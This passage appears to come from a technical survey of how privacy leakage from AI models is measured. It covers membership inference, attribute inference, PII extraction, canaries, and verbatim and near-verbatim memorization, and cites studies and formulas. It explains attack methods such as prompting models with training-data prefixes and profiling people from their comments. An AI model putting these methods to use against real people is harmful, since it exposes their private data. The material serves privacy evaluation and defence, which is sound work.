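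The repair greatly changes the results. *Leak It* cites an attack called Min-K%, which scores a passage by its least probable words. The attack's AUC was about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 on Wikipedia pages from the Pile's own split. *Leak It* also gives an AUC for blind word counting of 0.97 on WikiMIA and 0.65 on MIMIR, where dates alone gave 0.56.

That 0.65 is still high for a supposedly clean split. One possible cause is that MIMIR limits how many phrases its members and non-members may share, which could make the wording of the two groups differ. So even on a good benchmark, an evaluator should also run a blind attack and credit the real attack only with its improvement over the blind one. In *Leak It*, the strongest signal from the model's output raised the blind classifier's AUC by 0.009, which is consistent with zero.

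The hospital can test for membership leakage more easily than an outside researcher, because it can hold back a random group of patients before training. It has to select whole patients rather than individual files. Otherwise some of Anna's files end up in training and similar ones among the "non-members", and the test understates her risk.

### Near chance on average, near certainty for a few

A clean benchmark can still hide individuals behind an average. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how exposed each patient was, using seven medical datasets that included X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that any given record was in the training data of half the models. They then computed an AUC for every single record:

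AUC = Φ((μ_with − μ_without) / √(σ²_with + σ²_without))

The μs and σs are the averages and standard deviations of LiRA's two curves, and Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. In the example above, Anna's AUC would be about 0.98, and the patient with the easy file would have an AUC of about 0.56. A patient with several records gets the highest score among them, since identifying one record is enough.

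The attack's performance, averaged over all records as usual, was close to random guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of patients who were highly vulnerable to it. According to Knolle and colleagues, the overall true positive rate failed to reflect how exposed these patients were, even when measured at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model, 1 in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type, and 1 in 10 with a much larger model that also made better diagnoses. The photographs carry no patient identifiers, so each one counted as a separate patient. On a much bigger set of chest X-rays, the attack was less successful, but the trend was similar.

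The exposed patients often came from small groups. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were overrepresented by 31%. In a mammogram dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable images as in the whole set, although the models had only learned to predict breast density.

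Differential privacy reduced the exposure, but with a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record, some patients' scores still exceeded the limit for a single record because those patients had contributed several records.

These scores come from an experiment with 200 models, and a real attacker with fewer resources would probably do worse. Knolle and colleagues also tried a low-resource attack on two public X-ray models, using a single ready-made reference model, and got overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so the attack might partly be detecting the hospital rather than membership, a weakness Das and colleagues found elsewhere. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that a real attacker would face one too. Their results for individual patients don't have this problem, because those results compare models on the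 same record.

### What does an attacker learn from membership?

How much a membership attack harms a patient depends on what being in the training data reveals about her, so even an attack with an AUC of 0.98 may do little harm. Suppose a hospital trains a model on all its patients, 12% of whom have depression. An attacker who learns that Anna's record was in the training data can infer only a 12% chance that she has depression. The attacker also learns which hospital treated her, which she might mind. If the model was instead trained on a depression registry, learning that her record was included reveals her diagnosis.

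Membership in a patient registry can reveal a disease even if the registry has no column for it. Knolle and colleagues cite a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether a cancer immunotherapy will work. Someone with a copy of a patient's blood results, which might look unremarkable, could learn from a successful membership inference attack that the patient has cancer. Data from addiction clinics and mental health studies raise the same concern.

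By contrast, if a developer trained on a public web page that lists a shop's opening hours, a membership test reveals only that the developer collected something anyone can read. People also run membership tests to find out whether a developer used a copyrighted book, whether a benchmark's questions got into the training data, or whether a model still shows traces of data that the developer tried to remove. In these cases, exposing membership is the purpose, and the main danger is a false accusation.

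The same AUC can occur with a severe disclosure or none at all, so an evaluator has to look at the dataset to tell which. Tonekaboni and colleagues partly account for this in their test for models of patient histories. They point out that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially when the records carry no names, and they fail a model only if the information that reveals membership also singles out one person. In their experiment, even long stretches of a patient's history did not clearly separate members from non-members.

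### Harm or audit signal?

Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. Their central argument is that if the training data cover only part of a population, a person can plausibly deny being in them, because the record the attacker matched might belong to someone else with the same age, sex and postcode. If the data cover the whole population, as a census does, everyone is a member and there is nothing to discover.

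Jebreel and colleagues also reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether the target model generalized well, whether it was accurate enough to deploy, whether the attack kept a precision of 95% when one candidate in ten was a member, and whether the attack required a practical amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions. LiRA was precise enough on four of its five datasets but required too much computation. They conclude that developers who add noise to protect against these attacks may be giving up accuracy for little benefit, and in medicine lower accuracy can mean missed diagnoses.

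The dilemma doesn't cover the disease registry. A depression registry may include only some of the people with depression, so membership isn't obvious, but everyone in it has depression, so membership reveals the diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a dataset can itself violate privacy, as Domingo-Ferrer had before them. The remaining protection is deniability, which is strong if the attacker knows only an age and a postcode, but weak if the attacker has a heart recording that fits nobody else. In the emergency records, the attack's AUC stayed high for some patients even when Knolle and colleagues limited the attacker to age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

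An attacker also does not need to be certain. An insurer who is 88% sure that Anna is in a depression registry is at least 88% sure that she has depression, and could turn her down for it. Jebreel and colleagues' standard of near-perfect precision fits the needs of a court better than those of an insurer.

The practical objections are harder to dismiss. Knolle and colleagues took steps against overfitting, and their models were close to published ones in accuracy, so bad training does not explain the exposure. But they did not show that an attack that takes little compute can reliably pick out the exposed patients in a model someone else has trained.

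Much of the disagreement goes away if we treat a membership test as an audit signal, or evidence that a record left a trace in the model, whether or not anyone could exploit it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leakage and treats attribute inference and extraction as stronger attacks. On this reading, an AUC of 0.98 for Anna's file gives the hospital a reason to investigate, and the severity of the leak depends on what else the trace allows.

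The trace can also hurt patients without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without a patient's old records on the same patient's later ones. The average difference was small, but for some records the predicted probability of a diagnosis changed by more than 70 percentage points. In simulated deployments, models were more likely to miss a new condition if they had been trained on the patient's earlier records, which didn't show it. Some effects appeared in heart recordings made more than 25 years after the last one used for training. To protect these patients, a hospital would first have to identify them, which is difficult because it normally removes their names before training.

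## How are leaked attributes and personal details measured?

A correct guess about Anna Brandt's diagnosis may come from what the hospital's model learned about other patients rather than from her own file. An evaluator measuring leaked attributes or personal details therefore has to find out where a correct answer came from.

### Attack or educated guess?

If someone leaves the income question on a survey blank, a statistician can estimate the answer from the person's age, job and education. This is called imputation, and survey statisticians have studied it since the 1970s. Anyone who knows most of a record can do it without an AI model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether published attacks on models achieved anything more than imputation.

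Suppose an attacker has partial files on 10,000 of the hospital's patients, 12% of whom have depression, and wants to name 100 who have it. The results might look like this:

| How the attacker picks 100 patients | How many have depression |
|---|---|
| At random | 12 |
| From public statistics on age and medicines | 40 |
| With a model trained only on other patients | 54 |
| With a model trained on these patients too | 55 |

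The hospital's model gives the attacker 15 more correct names than public statistics do, but only one of the 15 depends on the hospital having trained on these patients' files. Comparing the last two rows is a counterfactual test because the attacker attempts the same guess with and without the person's record in the training data.

Stibbe and colleagues' depression experiment was a version of this test that needed less computation. It used held-out patients in place of the missing records, so it gave only an average for the group. To test one patient, an evaluator has to remove that patient's record, retrain the model and repeat the attack. Training runs also differ by chance, so a reliable result for one person requires training many models.

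Jayaraman and Evans first tried several attacks on US census records, with race as the hidden value. Always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack, which also used imputation, 83%. Two attacks that ignored how common each race was were right only 6% of the time.

They then gave the attacker a task closer to the one in the example. They trained a model on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had, and the attacker had to name 100 Hispanic patients among 10,000 in the training data. A random choice would be right 28% of the time. How much the model helped depended on how many complete records of other patients the attacker already had:

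| Records the attacker already has | Imputation alone | Imputation plus querying the model | Imputation plus reading the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

One attack infers whether people are Hispanic by reading a model's internals. It finds the ten neurons (the network's small computing units) whose activity best tracks Hispanic ethnicity in the attacker's own records, then checks how active they are for each target. This doubles the success rate when the attacker has 50 records, but an attacker with 5,000 hardly needs the model.

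### Whose record does the guess depend on?

The neuron attack found an average of 38.6 Hispanic patients per run, over five runs, whom imputation had confidently placed in the majority. Jayaraman and Evans removed those patients from the training data, retrained the model and attacked it again. On average, 23.4 of the 38.6 were still exposed, and 10.8 other patients were newly exposed. The model might have memorized the 15 or so who were no longer exposed, but the appearance of about 11 new ones suggests that much of the change was ordinary variation between training runs.

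Differential privacy did not stop the attack either. With ε = 1, the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, but the neuron attack worked about as well as before. An attacker with 50 records was right 46% of the time, 22 percentage points more than with imputation alone. Jayaraman and Evans also tested an attacker with 5,000 records, which was right for 49% of patients in the training data and 48% of patients outside it.

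An evaluator could report either the 22 points or the 1 point as the attacker's "advantage". The 22 points measure what the attacker gains from having the model, and the 1 point measures what the attacker gains from the model having trained on the target's record. Differential privacy for individual records limits only the second gain. Evaluators who report a single advantage should state which comparison they made.

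Some researchers regard inference from general statistics as science, not a privacy violation. Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk if the attacker could get the same statistics elsewhere, but they see a legitimate reason for alarm if the model is the only source. Anna is harmed in the same way whether an insurer learns of her depression from her own record or from a pattern in other people's, but the remedies differ. She can prevent a leak from her own record by keeping it out of the training data. To prevent inference from other people's records, the hospital would have to restrict access to the model or change what the model reveals.

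### Attributes that a model reads out of someone's writing

A language model can also infer facts about people from text that an attacker gives it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this unusual turn.

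Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled what they could tell about each writer, such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched their label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. The location result is more impressive than the one for sex because a location is much harder to guess by chance.

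The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found nothing beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. A counterfactual test would therefore probably find little or no leakage, and training with differential privacy would not help the people who wrote the comments. The attack also differs from a model passing on something another user told it, because the attacker supplies the text.

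The 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers' own judgements, which the commenters never confirmed, and it covers only attributes about which a human reader was at least "quite certain". It doesn't measure how often the model would make a confident wrong guess about someone whose comments reveal nothing. Because people produced the labels, the experiment also can't show that GPT-4 infers more than a careful reader could. It does show that GPT-4 can profile people at about 1/100 of the cost and 1/240 of the time of human readers, so an attacker can profile far more people.

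Even after a commercial tool deleted places, names, dates and numbers from the comments, GPT-4 got the location right about 55% of the time, often from local slang or context.

These results date from 2023, and models have improved much since, so the best ones can probably now score above 85.5%. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, ran a similar test on ten openly available models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 525 invented conversations. Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models did better than Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023. Size alone didn't reliably predict performance, since Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat a Qwen3 model with 14 billion.

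A graded evaluation should report this ability separately from leaks of training data. Both can reveal an attribute and cause equally severe harm, but cleaning the training data prevents only the leaks.

### Three ways to look for a personal detail

Phone numbers and email addresses are harder to infer than a diagnosis, so a correct answer is better evidence of memorization. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, set out three tasks that differ in how much the attacker knows:

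- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever personal details the model generates.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with a personal detail blanked out, and tries to fill the blank.
- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

"Extraction" here means recovering any personal detail, even a single name, whereas verbatim extraction means recovering a passage. A single name can do harm if everyone in the training data has the same illness, as in a disease registry.

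In the inference task, the attacker chooses from a list of candidates, which makes a correct guess by chance more likely than in the reconstruction task, where there is no list. A 5% success rate at finding a phone number could therefore be weak evidence of a leak in the inference task and strong evidence in the reconstruction task.

Lukas and colleagues tested how well personal details could be extracted from GPT-2 models they had trained further on private-style data, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model and used software to identify the personal details in the output. The large version of GPT-2 revealed 23% of the details in the court cases, and 30% of the details it generated appeared in those cases. In a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, both figures were about 3%.

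The researchers generated 13 million tokens from the public GPT-2 model and excluded every detail that appeared there, so that details the model could already produce weren't counted as leaks from the private data. This is a counterfactual test for a whole dataset instead of one record. They acknowledge that it can miss some leaks. If a private file says that a celebrity has Alzheimer's, the celebrity's name doesn't count as a leak because the public model could already produce it, even though the diagnosis is new.

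### Counting real details and invented ones

A language model can easily make up an email address that looks real but belongs to nobody, so Makhlouf and colleagues counted an address or phone number as leaked only if they found it in the training data. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. They checked against 86,689 real email addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from those emails.

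In one test, a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses in each run of 5,000 attempts, but only 27 of them were in the Enron data. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were in the data. Counting every string in the right format would have given a total about 60 times the verified leakage.

Other ways of querying the models recovered more. The next table gives the average number of real details per run, for an attacker who knows only what an email looks like and for one who knows the opening words of real training emails:

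| Model and number of parameters | Addresses, format only | Addresses, real opening words | Phone numbers, format only | Phone numbers, real opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 7 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 88 | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 172 | 163 | 58 | 58 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 263 | 184 | 90 | 74 |
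| GPT-J, 6 billion | 374 | 413 | 76 | 180 |

Larger models generally leaked more, and a larger share of what they wrote was real. When the attacker knew only the format, the share of real addresses rose from 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model to 7.5% for GPT-J. When the attacker knew real training text, the results for addresses changed little, but GPT-J leaked more than twice as many phone numbers. All seven models are small by current standards, and the counts leave out any real details the models learned from other parts of the Pile.

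Even a verified email address may be a lucky guess, because many companies build addresses from first and last names and a model can learn the pattern. Across all the runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times. Lucky guesses should depend much less on how often an address appeared, which suggests that chance explains only a small part of these results.

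Checking is harder when a company keeps its training data secret. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, looked for personal details and passwords in code written by five commercial models. They searched for each candidate on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and two of the researchers read the matches to rule out test data and made-up examples. They confirmed an average of 92.6 leaks per model and labelled the candidates they couldn't verify "potential". A match on GitHub proves that the detail exists in public code, but not that the model learned it there.

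Invented details need a separate count because they do a different kind of harm. A made-up phone number may belong to a stranger who then gets unwanted calls, and Anna could lose a job over a false diagnosis. Neither is a leak, and removing every real phone number from the training data would not stop the model from inventing new ones. Invented details can also protect people, because an attacker with 1,632 addresses doesn't know which 27 are real. That protection is weak for email, since the attacker can easily write to every address.

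### When the attacker's text gives the answer away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks come from hints in the text that evaluators feed to the model. They measure the hint as

overlap = length of the longest string shared by the text and the detail / length of the detail

Suppose Anna's email address is anna.brandt@example.org and the text already contains "anna.brandt". The shared string has 11 of the address's 23 characters, an overlap of about 48%. The overlap can be even higher when a page lists a fax number just before a phone number. If the two numbers differ only in the last digit, the overlap is 90%.

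Luo and colleagues tested three models in 32 languages. They gave the largest, with 13 billion parameters, the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in its training data. It completed 527 addresses, about 1% of those tested, and 118 phone numbers, about 0.2%. The average overlap was 90% for the addresses it got right and 50% for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 85% and 18%. Among cases with an overlap below 50%, the success rate was close to zero. The researchers conclude that earlier studies mistook pattern completion for memorization.

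Their filter may throw out some real memorization, because a model can memorize an address that also happens to contain its owner's name. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the address or guessed it from the name. An evaluator can try the same hints with people outside the training data, or pair a detail with the opening of an unrelated text and see if the model still produces it.

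Hints don't explain Makhlouf and colleagues' result either, since their format-only attack contained no text from any real email and still recovered hundreds of addresses. Repetition probably accounts for much of the difference. An Enron employee's signature could appear in dozens of messages and quoted replies, whereas Luo and colleagues took personal details from a general collection of web pages, where most people's details may be much rarer.

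An email address that a model correctly guesses from Anna's name is as usable as one it memorized. But anyone who knows her name and her employer's usual address format could guess it too, so the model adds little. A phone number that the model produces without any hint is a more serious finding. An evaluation that reports only the total number of correct details would hide this difference.

### Scattered mentions of one person

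A model might also learn about someone from many short mentions without memorizing any sentence about them. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) proposes a test for this called entity-level membership inference, which checks whether the training data contained information about a particular person or organisation. A positive result for Anna reveals that the data contained information about her, but none of her details, so it belongs to the membership level even though it concerns a named person.

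The test repeatedly prompts the model to identify a person from their name and a list of related names, for example with the list in a different order each time. The answers should agree if the model has information about the person and vary if it is making them up. A simple classifier uses the similarity of the answers to decide which is the case.

Zhu and Yang tried this on models whose training data are known, including the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. The best AUC was 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations. As with other membership tests, AUC is an incomplete measure. The version that scored 0.97 found only 26.5% of the known people at a false positive rate of 1%, while another with almost the same AUC found 72.5%.

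The choice of non-members may have made the task too easy. The known people were subjects of Wikipedia articles, and their related names came from those articles. For the unknown people, Zhu and Yang joined halves of two real names and added related names from unrelated articles. A list of people from one football club points to a consistent answer even if the model has no information about the player, while a random list does not. In the same test, a much larger Qwen model sometimes responded that the list looked like a random assortment. The AUC of 0.97 may therefore partly measure whether the clues fit together, much as earlier membership benchmarks measured dates and wording.

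The experiment also provides little evidence about private individuals, since someone with a Wikipedia article has a whole page of information in one place. A fairer test would use real people with related names that belong together, and would compare models trained with all mentions of them to models trained with none. Finding every mention is difficult. Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob a secret. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the secret in Bob's replies, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves it in another conversation where Bob tells someone else.

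## How is verbatim and near-verbatim reproduction measured?

If the hospital's model writes out the doctor's note about Anna Brandt word for word, it is unlikely to have guessed it, because a long note could be worded in so many other ways. That makes reproduced text easier to recognise as a leak than a correct diagnosis or email address. The leak is harder to quantify, because the model may produce the note once in seven tries or once in a million, exactly or with a few words changed, and perhaps only after someone has typed in half of it. The most common test reduces all of this to a yes or no, while other measures quantify some of these differences.

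### Planting a secret

An evaluator who doesn't know which secrets a model has memorized can plant one in its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a "canary", the sentence "The random number is 281265017", to a collection of financial news articles and trained a small language model on the result. Nothing else in the articles could help the model predict that number, so if the model assigns it a higher probability than other random numbers, the canary must be the cause.

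They then computed how probable the trained model found the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and ranked the numbers. The planted one came first. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit. The ranking gives a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

With a billion candidates, a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 30, one ranked thousandth has about 20, and one ranked in the middle has 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when working down the list.

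Exposure can detect a trace of a secret long before the model would output it, so a high exposure doesn't mean that a user will see the secret. In the experiment, the planted number ranked first overall, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. A program that always took the most probable next digit would therefore have got the first digit wrong.

The researchers also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted phrases of random words in the training data, each between one and 10,000 times. The model showed no sign of memorizing phrases that appeared very rarely. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of candidates but is too low for the researchers' extraction methods to recover it.

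Evaluators still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models, where it can reveal slight memorization of a planted code that never appears in the model's answers. The paper notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates. An exposure of 13 is almost the maximum for a four-digit PIN, but for a ten-digit phone number it leaves an attacker with more than a million candidates.

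The hospital could plant invented phone numbers in its training data to measure how readily its training process stores a number that appears once or ten times, but this would not show whether the model has stored Anna's number.

### One prompt and one answer

For real training text, evaluators mostly use a pass/fail test called discoverable extraction. They give the model a prefix from the text and check whether greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, produces the exact suffix. Developers report the results for new models, including Google's Gemma.

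*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used suffixes of 50 tokens, about 25 words in its data, and found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training text. The earlier attack on GPT-2 found about 600 passages, which established a minimum of only 0.00000015%. The models and training sets differ, but much of the gap comes from prompting with real training text instead of searching through whatever the model generates.

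Larger models reproduced more, and models were more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the training data. To check that the larger models weren't just better at predicting text, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had a different training set. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The researchers deliberately oversampled repeated passages, so 40% is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole training set.

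The greedy test counts only exact copies produced on the first try, so it misses near-verbatim copies. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocks any token that would complete a ten-token sequence found repeatedly in the training data. The filter made exact copies of those sequences impossible and made the output less similar to the training text, but the models still produced some close copies with a misspelled word, different spacing, or "&" in place of "and". A person would regard many of these as the same text.

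Ippolito and colleagues also repeated the extraction test without the filter and accepted close matches, scoring them by how many short word sequences the two texts shared. This as much as doubled the number of passages counted as memorized. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warn that it may include some passages wrongly and miss others. The objection to exact matching doesn't depend on the cut-off, because if the hospital installed a filter like theirs, its model could score zero on a verbatim test and still reveal nearly all of Anna's note.

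### How many tries does it take?

Most products draw tokens at random, so a user can ask again and get a different answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replace the greedy test's yes or no with a probability. The chance that the model produces a particular 50-token suffix in one try is the product of the chances of its tokens:

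p_z = Pr(token 1 | prefix) × Pr(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × Pr(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gave each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, it would produce the whole suffix only about 0.5% of the time. A p_z of several per cent therefore requires the model to give nearly every token a very high probability.

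The evaluator can find p_z by running the real passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token, without generating any text. This takes about as much compute as the greedy test.

The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n tries produce it at least once with probability p or more, which means that

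n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Meta's LLaMA 1 model with 13 billion parameters produces the next 50 tokens of one passage exactly with probability p_z = 0.1431, or about once in seven tries. A user needs 15 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once (log(0.1)/log(0.8569), rounded up). If p_z were 0.001, the user would need about 2,300 tries.

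A greedy test, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss a passage that random sampling would sometimes reproduce in full. Hayes and colleagues give an example from the training data of Pythia 12B. The greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens, but the original's next token was only the model's second choice, so the greedy output chose a different token and diverged. The test therefore counts the passage as not reproduced, although random sampling would have produced the entire original 16.2% of the time.

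The greedy test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With unlimited tries, the rate rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The greedy rate can also overstate leakage in ordinary use. If an attacker wants to be 99.9% sure of getting a passage from the smaller model, the share of extractable passages reaches 1.3% only after more than 169 tries. The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues compared the two at the same p, GPT-Neo leaked more passages at every number of tries.

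With enough tries, a model might produce a passage it wasn't trained on. The researchers tested this with 10,000 emails from outside the training data. Within 500,000 tries, the smaller Pythia model had a 90% chance of producing the suffix for 0.3% of those emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron training passages.

Hayes and colleagues leave n and p to the evaluator, because a developer might tolerate a stock phrase that appears within three tries but not a phone number that appears within three thousand. The evaluator can therefore take severity into account when choosing n and p, without changing the measurement of p_z. Limiting each user's queries gives less protection than the formula might suggest, because a thousand users who each enter the same prefix once make a thousand tries in total.

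*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also applies this approach to models that can fill in tokens in orders other than left to right. It multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens, each measured at the step where the model fills in that token.

### Adding up the near-copies

A reader would also recognise some inexact versions of the *Gatsby* passage. The version produced by greedy decoding has a probability of 0.1477, and another close version has 0.0671. Together with the exact copy, they bring the chance of a recognisable copy to about 36% per try.

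Cooper and colleagues define near-verbatim risk as the total probability of all continuations within a chosen edit distance of the original. The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If the limit is ε edits,

near-verbatim risk = Σ Pr(v | prefix), summed over every continuation v within ε edits of the original

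When ε = 0, the sum contains only the exact copy, so it equals p_z. The researchers mostly use ε = 5 for suffixes of 50 tokens.

The probabilities of all near-copies of a passage are too numerous to add up directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens of a 50-token passage, and the full sum also covers insertions and deletions and allows up to five edits. An evaluator could instead generate many answers and count the near-copies, but reliably estimating a risk of 0.001 takes about 100,000 answers per passage.

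Most of the trillion variants have almost no chance of appearing, so the researchers search for the few that matter. Their method, constrained beam search, works like this:

1. Enter the prefix and keep the 20 most probable first tokens.
2. Extend each of these 20 beginnings with each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 longer beginnings.
3. Keep the 20 most probable and repeat until the texts are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all 800.
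4. Add up the probabilities of the texts that are within five edits of the original.

The search is "constrained" because, like the sampling method under test, it considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Each text in the sum is therefore a near-copy that the sampling method could produce, with a known probability. The total is a lower bound on the risk because the search can miss some near-copies. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 answers.

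The search finds most texts with a probability above 0.001 because they rarely depart from the model's first choice of token. A token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 1/2, so ten of them would push the probability of the whole text below 0.001. A 50-token text above that level can therefore contain at most nine. Such texts stay near the top of the ranking at almost every step, so the search tends to keep them.

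For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability of a near-copy is at least 0.716, five times the probability of an exact copy. Two tries are enough for a 90% chance of a near-copy, compared with 15 for an exact copy.

Cooper and colleagues compared the measures on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the share of passages that count as extracted:

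| What counts as extraction | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The total probability is at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The same model and passages can therefore yield a rate of 0.61% or more than four times that, depending on the definition. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so predictable sentences alone don't explain the matches found under the looser definition.

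Counting near-copies can raise a passage's measured risk from zero to a very high level. In a test of Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extractable only when near-copies were included. Of these, 1,289 had an exact-copy probability of zero, and the highest near-verbatim risk among the 1,606 was 0.863. The probability can be zero because the model sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so one token outside that set rules out an exact copy. The differences between the near-copies and the original text were often as small as a space next to a dash, and may come from different editions of the novel.

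Edit distance counts all edits equally, so it works better for novels than for medical records. Dropping "no" from "no history of depression" is a single edit, but it reverses what the note says about the patient. Changing one digit of the patient's phone number gives an attacker the wrong number. A tolerance of five edits is reasonable for measuring how much of a text a model reproduces, but not for deciding whether it has disclosed a correct fact.

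### Why an average says little about one book

Suppose a model has memorized all of one book and nothing from 199 others of equal length. An evaluator who samples passages at random from the 200 books will report a rate of about 0.5%. That rate is accurate for the collection, but no author can learn from it how much of their own book the model memorized.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

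To measure individual books, the researchers moved through each one in steps of ten characters. At every step they took 50 tokens as the prefix and computed the probability of the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The next table gives the coverage of a famous book and a less famous one, *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those suing Meta:

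| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% threshold | *Harry Potter*, 50% threshold | *Sandman Slim*, 1% threshold | *Sandman Slim*, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Larger models usually memorize more, and they do for *Harry Potter*, but at the 50% threshold the smallest model has the highest coverage of *Sandman Slim*.

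Models of similar size differed too. At a threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8% and DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9%. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most books. The researchers deliberately chose half of the 200 books, many of them popular or by authors in the lawsuit, so the results don't show what share of all books a model memorizes.

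High coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book out of the model, because each prefix in the test is real text from the book. To test this for *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings where it stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, which the researchers describe as an extreme case. A reader could not infer this from the 0.6% average or the result for *Sandman Slim*.

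### How the lengths of the prompt and the match set the result

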